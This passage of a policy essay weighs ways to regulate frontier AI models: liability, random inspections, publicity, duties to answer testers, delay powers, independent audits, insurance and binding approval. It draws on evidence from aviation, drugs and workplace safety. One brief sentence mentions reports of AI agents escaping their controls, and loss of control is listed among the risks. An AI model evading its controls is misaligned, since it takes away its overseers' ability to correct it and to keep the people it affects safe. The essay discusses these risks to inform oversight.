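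Polinsky and Shavell seem right about the evidence, since the effect of liability is hard to isolate when a company faces regulators, reporters and plaintiffs over the same defect. But their argument may not apply to frontier models, even if it holds for products like treadmills. It depends heavily on customers who can punish a dangerous seller and on regulators who already set standards, and both put less pressure on AI developers.

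Lawsuits can also discourage useful products. Around 1990, patients with failed jaw implants began suing DuPont, which had supplied a material for the implants, after the much smaller manufacturer went bankrupt. Some large suppliers stopped selling to implant makers because they earned little from them and faced potentially enormous legal bills. In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices and found that implant patenting fell by roughly a third.

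In 1998 Congress gave suppliers of implant materials some protection from these suits. Fewer patents do not necessarily mean worse care, because some of the implants that were never developed might have been dangerous. But the study shows that the burden of liability can fall on companies and patients who had nothing to do with the original defect. Frontier developers might likewise refuse to supply hospitals if they expected medical claims to cost more than hospitals paid them.

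### What inspections and publicity do

Stronger evidence about enforcement comes from workplace safety, because California's regulator chose some employers in hazardous industries for inspection at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 that were eligible but not chosen. Relative to the others, the inspected workplaces saw injuries fall by about 9% and the cost of injury claims fall by 26%. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales.

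Because workplaces were chosen for inspection at random, the employers' own attitudes to safety are unlikely to explain the difference. The study also measured injuries, whereas most research on the GDPR has counted trackers or buttons. But an inspector can point out hazards, order repairs and impose fines in one visit, so the experiment cannot show which of these helped, and part of the benefit may have come from advice.

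Matthew Johnson, one of the three researchers, later studied the effect of publicity on its own. From 2009 the federal workplace regulator, OSHA, generally issued a press release when an employer's penalties reached about $40,000. Employers just above and just below that level faced nearly the same penalties, but only those above it were likely to get a press release. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), Johnson found that after a press release, other nearby workplaces in the same industry broke fewer rules and had fewer injuries. He estimated that OSHA would have needed 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

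This fits the spread of cookie reject buttons in France after the fines, and Peloton backing down after the public warning. Publicity costs the regulator little and reaches companies it has never contacted. It probably works best when other companies believe they could be next, so the regulator may need some inspections and penalties to publicise.

Together, the studies favour enforcement that companies consider likely, that comes soon and that other people hear about. None of them directly compares a tenfold larger penalty with a tenfold faster one, and if penalties were trivial, companies would eventually fear publicity less. The penalty must also exceed what a company gains by taking the risk, as the Pinto figures show. Above that level, raising the maximum penalty may change little if the company doesn't expect to pay it.

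### Disasters and published weights

This evidence concerns harms frequent enough to count. Peloton had dozens of warnings before the recall, many of them about trapped objects or pets. A frontier model's first serious harm might be too large for any later penalty to address. Reports of jailbreaks, and of agents escaping their controls without causing much damage, could provide similar early warnings, but only if developers have to disclose them.

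Investors are also bad at predicting very large liabilities. Jarrell and Peltzman tried to compare share-price losses with the real cost of the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that A. H. Robins withdrew in 1974. The company had lost about $150m in market value. They estimated its legal bills at $38m in 1974 money and suggested that the loss in value was probably larger than the harm warranted. Robins filed for bankruptcy in 1985, soon after the paper appeared, and eventually had to provide more than $2bn for injured women. If neither investors nor economists foresaw this ten years after the withdrawal, a developer's share price is unlikely to give adequate warning of a rare catastrophe.

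Whether a recall can stop further harm depends on how people access the model. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can recall it more completely than Peloton could recall a treadmill. Anthropic cut off every user of Fable 5 within hours, while Peloton had to ask owners to stop using their machines and claim refunds.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer fully withdraw the model. An authority could order the developer to remove the files from its website, press hosting services to do the same, and tell cloud companies to stop running the model. These measures would deter many businesses from using it, because they have reputations and assets to protect, but would not affect copies on private computers or versions that other people have already modified. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing its LLaMA model with approved researchers, somebody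 posted the weights online. Meta asked websites to remove them, but copies continued to circulate.

Recalls of ordinary products are incomplete too. Bromiley and Marcus put the share of drivers who ignore a recall notice at over 30%. Most of these drivers would presumably prefer a safe car, and the repair is free. But someone who wants to use a model for a cyberattack wants to keep its dangerous ability. If 100,000 people downloaded a model and 99% of them deleted it when asked, 1,000 copies would remain. These would probably include the copies held by the people most likely to misuse the model, and each could be copied again in minutes.

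How long a released model remains dangerous depends on what it can do. If it finds flaws in software, companies can repair them, and an old model may become less useful to attackers. If it helps someone make a pathogen, there may be no equivalent repair. A fine could still discourage the developer from publishing its next model, but it would not remove existing copies of this one.

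## How could advice before launch be tied to binding power?

Governments have several ways to give advice legal force without waiting for harm. They can make a developer respond to the advice, publish it, delay the launch while officials check, or let courts consider the advice. They can also require audits or insurance, or keep a product off the market until they approve it. Governments have used all of these in other industries, and most now have supporters in the debate over frontier models.

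### A duty to answer

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, issues recommendations that are not binding, but federal law requires the transportation secretary to answer each one in writing within 90 days. The secretary must say whether the department will adopt all, part or none of the recommendation, with a timetable for what it accepts and reasons for what it refuses.

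The board has long reported that recipients adopt about four in five of its recommendations. That figure includes airlines and manufacturers, which have no duty to reply, so it does not isolate the effect of the duty. It also does not measure how quickly recipients act. After a fuel tank exploded on TWA Flight 800 in 1996, killing 230 people, the board urged the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to reduce flammable vapour in tanks, but the FAA did not issue its rule until 2008.

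A similar duty to answer testers' findings would be a small burden for an AI developer. It would also fill the largest gap in the record of voluntary testing, since nobody outside the companies knows what share of the findings they acted on. But a company could answer every finding by calling its existing safeguards adequate. The transportation secretary has to defend a refusal to Congress, and a developer's answers would have to go to someone else who could object.

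Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that a supervisor would read the full record of each decision, and the public would see a summary showing who made it and whether anyone had challenged it. The supervisor would keep the challengers' names private so that junior staff could object safely.

### Publishing the findings

Los Angeles County began putting hygiene grades in restaurant windows in 1998. In 2003, Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found that inspection scores had risen and hospital admissions for food poisoning had fallen by 20%. In 2019, Daniel Ho and colleagues re-examined the admissions with more data and attributed the fall to an earlier salmonella outbreak that had distorted the comparison. Restaurants may have responded to the grades without making customers any healthier.

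For frontier models, Anthropic (2026) proposes a law under which an independent evaluator would publish a review of each developer's risk report, including any disagreement about the level of risk. The evaluator would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise publish its concerns freely, including concerns about how the developer behaved during the review.

Some findings have to stay secret, because publishing a jailbreak shows others how to use it. But Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on a proposal by OpenAI, warns that exceptions for security and trade secrets could cover almost anything if the developer chooses what to withhold. Khan proposes filing the full version with a regulator, who can check what the public version leaves out.

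### A limited power to delay

American merger law lets officials delay a deal that they cannot forbid on their own. Companies planning a large merger must notify the antitrust agencies and then wait, usually for 30 days. The agencies can extend the wait by demanding more documents, which they do for roughly 2% of deals, but they have to persuade a court to stop the merger.

Requiring companies to report mergers in advance seems to change what they do. In *Stealth Consolidation* (2019), the economist Thomas Wollmann studied a change in the law that exempted many smaller deals from this requirement starting in 2001. Investigations of those deals almost stopped, and mergers between competitors rose sharply among them, but not among the deals that companies still had to report.

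OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law is weaker. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before release, but it could not block a launch, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Khan points out that the rule would therefore bind developers only if CAISI had enough staff to keep up. If CAISI could examine two models at a time and four arrived in the same week, two might launch untested.

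Anthropic's proposal would give an agency more power, with limits on its use. The agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrected a violation or, in extreme cases, restrictions on a model already in use. It could act only on listed grounds, rather than on its own opinion of the risk. These grounds include a missing evaluation, an evaluator who had too little time or access, and an assessment that found a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite the safeguards.

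Anthropic suggests that lawmakers could also require the agency to sue to impose any remedy. In an emergency, the agency could impose one immediately, but it would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. Under rules like these, Lutnick would have needed a listed ground for restricting Fable 5 in June, and Anthropic could have asked a court for a quick decision.

The length of the delay is hard to set. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, notes that testers and developers may disagree about how serious a flaw is and how to fix it, and that even agreed repairs take time. Trump's order allows 30 days for all of this. Letting officials extend the deadline would help, but they could use that power to hold up a launch indefinitely.

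Someone other than a government could hold the power to delay. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a supervisor inside each laboratory, with an employee's access and funded by contributions from all the laboratories to a shared fund. A concern would go first to a named senior person, then to the board, then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. The supervisor could stop training runs above a set size, the release of models above a set level of capability, and the use of autonomous agents outside a sealed test environment.

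A contract could tie advice before launch to binding power afterwards, without waiting for a law. New York's banks once supervised one another by agreement, through a clearing house that could examine, suspend and expel its members. But a laboratory that disliked the terms could refuse to sign, or negotiate the supervisor's powers so narrowly that it never had grounds to use them.

### Liability that depends on the advice

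A legislature could leave the launch decision to the developer but change what it pays if harm follows. American juries can already award punitive damages against a company that knowingly ignored a danger. In 1978 a California jury awarded $125m in such damages against Ford over a Pinto fire, and the judge cut the sum to $3.5m. A statute could make the amount easier to predict, for example by doubling damages whenever a developer had rejected a written warning about the flaw that caused the harm.

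In the earlier example, a $40m delay cuts the chance of a $5bn harm from 2% to 1%, but a developer that expects to pay damages in only half the cases where harm occurs launches without it. Suppose that rejecting the advice doubled the damages to $10bn. Launching without the delay would then cost the developer an expected $100m in damages. Delaying would cost it $65m, including $25m in expected damages, so it would delay, provided it could pay the full $10bn.

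The law can also reward companies for taking proper precautions. Since 2018 Ohio has given companies a defence against some data-breach lawsuits if their security followed a recognised standard. A similar defence would encourage developers to follow a reviewer's advice, but if the reviewer missed a danger, the victims might receive no compensation. Anthropic opposes any such protection for companies that comply with a federal law. OpenAI's blueprint also rejects a blanket exemption from liability for severe harms, though Khan notes that the blueprint reduces the whole subject to one principle.

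In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes a way to hold developers liable for the risk of disasters that no company could pay for. He argues that courts should award punitive damages after smaller accidents that could have been much worse. If a model caused $20m of damage, and the same behaviour had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a $1tn disaster, the developer would owe a further $1bn, the expected cost of that disaster.

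The Supreme Court might not allow punitive damages 50 times as large as the ordinary damages. It said in 2003 that punitive damages far above nine times the ordinary damages would rarely be constitutional. A jury would also struggle to tell a one-in-a-thousand chance from one in a million. A reviewer's written estimate from before the launch would help the jury, which is one reason to combine Weil's proposal with testing.

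### Audits and insurance

Both the Illinois law and the White House's September commitment rely on outside auditors. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the commitment lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Auditors whom a company chooses and pays also have a reason to please it. Arthur Andersen approved the energy company Enron's accounts while earning millions from it, and both firms collapsed.

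An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much auditors' independence matters. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a randomly selected group of factories, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*) instead assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less.

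The experiment made several changes at once, so it cannot show which one worked. But it supports the pooled fund that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose, and Anthropic's suggestion that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases. Models are harder to audit than factories, though, because a second inspector can check a pollution reading but may reasonably disagree about whether a model is dangerous.

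The Federation of American Scientists proposes another kind of independent review, in which federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, would assess the government's standards for testing frontier models and agencies would keep the final decision. The centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they do not need developers' money. However, they depend on the Defense Department, whose National Security Agency decides which models the current framework covers.

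Lawmakers could also make insurance compulsory, so that it covered developers that would not buy it by choice. American nuclear operators must buy about $500m of cover for each site and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident, which brings the total to roughly $16bn. Congress capped their liability in return. The same requirement for AI developers would fail if insurers refused to sell the cover, because it would then act as a ban that no official had chosen.

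### Binding approval

Drug approval gives advice more force than any of these arrangements. A company planning a clinical trial can ask the FDA how to design it. The company may ignore the answer, but the same agency will later decide whether it can sell the drug.

Requiring approval before sale has prevented harm on a large scale. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept asking for more evidence about the sedative thalidomide, and it never went on general sale in the United States. Elsewhere, it caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Congress tightened the rules in 1962. The economist Sam Peltzman later estimated that the new rules had cut the number of new drugs by more than half, though other researchers disputed how much of the fall was due to the rules.

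In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell identify several reasons why this system would fit frontier models badly if a government simply copied it:

- The product is hard to define. A pill stays the same after approval, but a developer can retrain a model or connect it to new tools.
- Nobody knows the full range of possible harms, so testers cannot be sure what to look for.
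- Harm can spread from one user or system to others, whereas a drug's side effects mostly stay with the patient.
- Many companies share the work of building a model, hosting it and turning it into products.

Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval. They think governments could overcome some of these problems by first learning from other AI rules and improving their tests.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a more flexible version in which a regulator that was not satisfied with a model could require more tests, more safeguards or further training instead of refusing it. Belfield also raises the possibility of requiring approval before training begins, as rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments already need approval in advance.

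### Who wants what

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft. He says the government should be able to block a model or reverse its release, but only over four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. Anthropic had earlier supported laws that only required developers to disclose information, because nobody yet knew what form the dangers would take. Amodei says the dangers are now clear enough for binding rules.

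Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that the power to block training that Amodei proposed in November would also cover models a company uses only internally. That would close the gap that the Hugging Face break-in exposed in reviews that start at launch. Amodei also wants a waiting period before a much more capable model can help to build its successors, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. According to CyberScoop, he could also accept limits on the computing power that developers use for research, but said he was more "enthusiastic" about blocking training, which rewards companies for safer technology.

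| Proposal | Would developers have to accept review? | Who could stop a launch? |
|---|---|---|
| **White House framework** | No | Nobody, under the framework itself |
| **OpenAI's blueprint** | Yes, for the most capable models | Nobody |
| **Anthropic's framework** | Yes, for the largest developers | An agency, perhaps only through a court |
| **Rosenbacke and colleagues** | By contract at first, later by law | A supervisor inside the laboratory |

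The White House prefers self-regulation, Duball reports, but critics regard its review as informal licensing because the threat of export controls backs it. Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the September commitment "in many ways a positive step" in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, but says it leaves other questions open. A week later, in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, Londono (2026) warned that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and puts protected speech at risk. By contrast, the Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the commitment will need binding enforcement or federal oversight behind it.

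Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to regulate AI. Steven Cohen, a public affairs professor at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed.

Lotz reports that OpenAI wants a federal law to replace the states' frontier rules, while Anthropic's Amodei wants it mainly to set a minimum that states can exceed. Khan warns that under OpenAI's proposed sequence, Congress could cancel working state laws years before CAISI has the methods to replace them.

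### Missed dangers, captured reviewers and foreign rivals

A model can pass every test and still be dangerous. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker withdrew it five years later after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes. AI testers have fewer tools than drug regulators, and Khan notes that they have no agreed way to measure loss of control or a system's ability to improve itself. These limits are a good reason to keep recalls and liability alongside approval, but testing is still useful because it has already found flaws that developers missed.

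Reviewers may also run out of time. Rosenbacke and colleagues want laboratories to publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. If a developer starts its next model before anyone has settled the questions about the last one, it builds up what they call "review debt".

A regulator with binding approval power can still depend on the companies it regulates. The FAA let Boeing check much of its own work on the 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people. An AI regulator would also be tempted to leave checks to developers, since they know their models best. The rules on auditors' pay and selection would help, and Khan thinks the government could do the assessments itself because there are only about five frontier laboratories.

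Opponents also argue that approval would slow American companies while foreign rivals pressed ahead. David Sacks accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, replies that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. Amodei would combine the rules with tighter controls on chip exports to China, a block on its remote use of data centres, and better protection against the theft of models. This answers the objection only as far as those controls work. A short, predictable delay would reduce the American lead much less than an approval process like the one for drugs, which Amodei says typically takes seven to eight years.

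Rules can also protect the companies that propose them. Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow. Anthropic's framework would exempt developers with less than $500m in yearly AI revenue, unless they spent more than $1bn a year on research. Small start-ups would therefore avoid the cost of complying, but a company spending that much to catch up with the leaders would not.

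### Would developers stop sharing bad news?

A developer that tells a reviewer about a problem may fear that the reviewer will use it to stop the launch. Aviation faced a similar difficulty. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing 92 people, after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Another airline's crew had narrowly avoided the same accident six weeks earlier, but the warning never reached TWA.

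The FAA set up a reporting scheme the next year, but pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, began receiving the reports instead. It removes names before sharing the lessons. The FAA does not use the reports as evidence, except in cases of accidents and crimes. It usually waives the penalty for an unintentional breach if the pilot reported it within ten days. NASA has received more than two million reports.

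In 2001 Denmark's parliament made incident reporting compulsory and confidential for aviation staff. The law protected people from punishment if they reported and allowed penalties if they did not. Reports from air traffic controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The increase suggests that fear of punishment had kept many incidents from being reported, though it does not prove that flying became safer.

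The American arrangements for AI look more like the FAA's first scheme than NASA's, because CAISI shares a department with the bureau that restricted Fable 5. California also sued OpenAI after the company voluntarily disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and other developers could conclude that OpenAI should have kept quiet. Punishment does not always end cooperation, since Anthropic offered officials more access after the order against it. But giving officials access to a model is different from volunteering bad news about it, and outsiders can see only the first.

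Aviation's protections for people who report problems cover honest mistakes by individuals. Protecting a company that knowingly launched a dangerous model would remove the threat of punishment that makes it careful. A law could instead stop officials from using the report itself against the developer, but still let them prove the breach from other evidence and punish concealment. Employees need protection too, since they may know about a problem that their managers would rather not report. Anthropic's framework would require anonymous channels for their concerns and ban contracts that stop them from going to the authorities.
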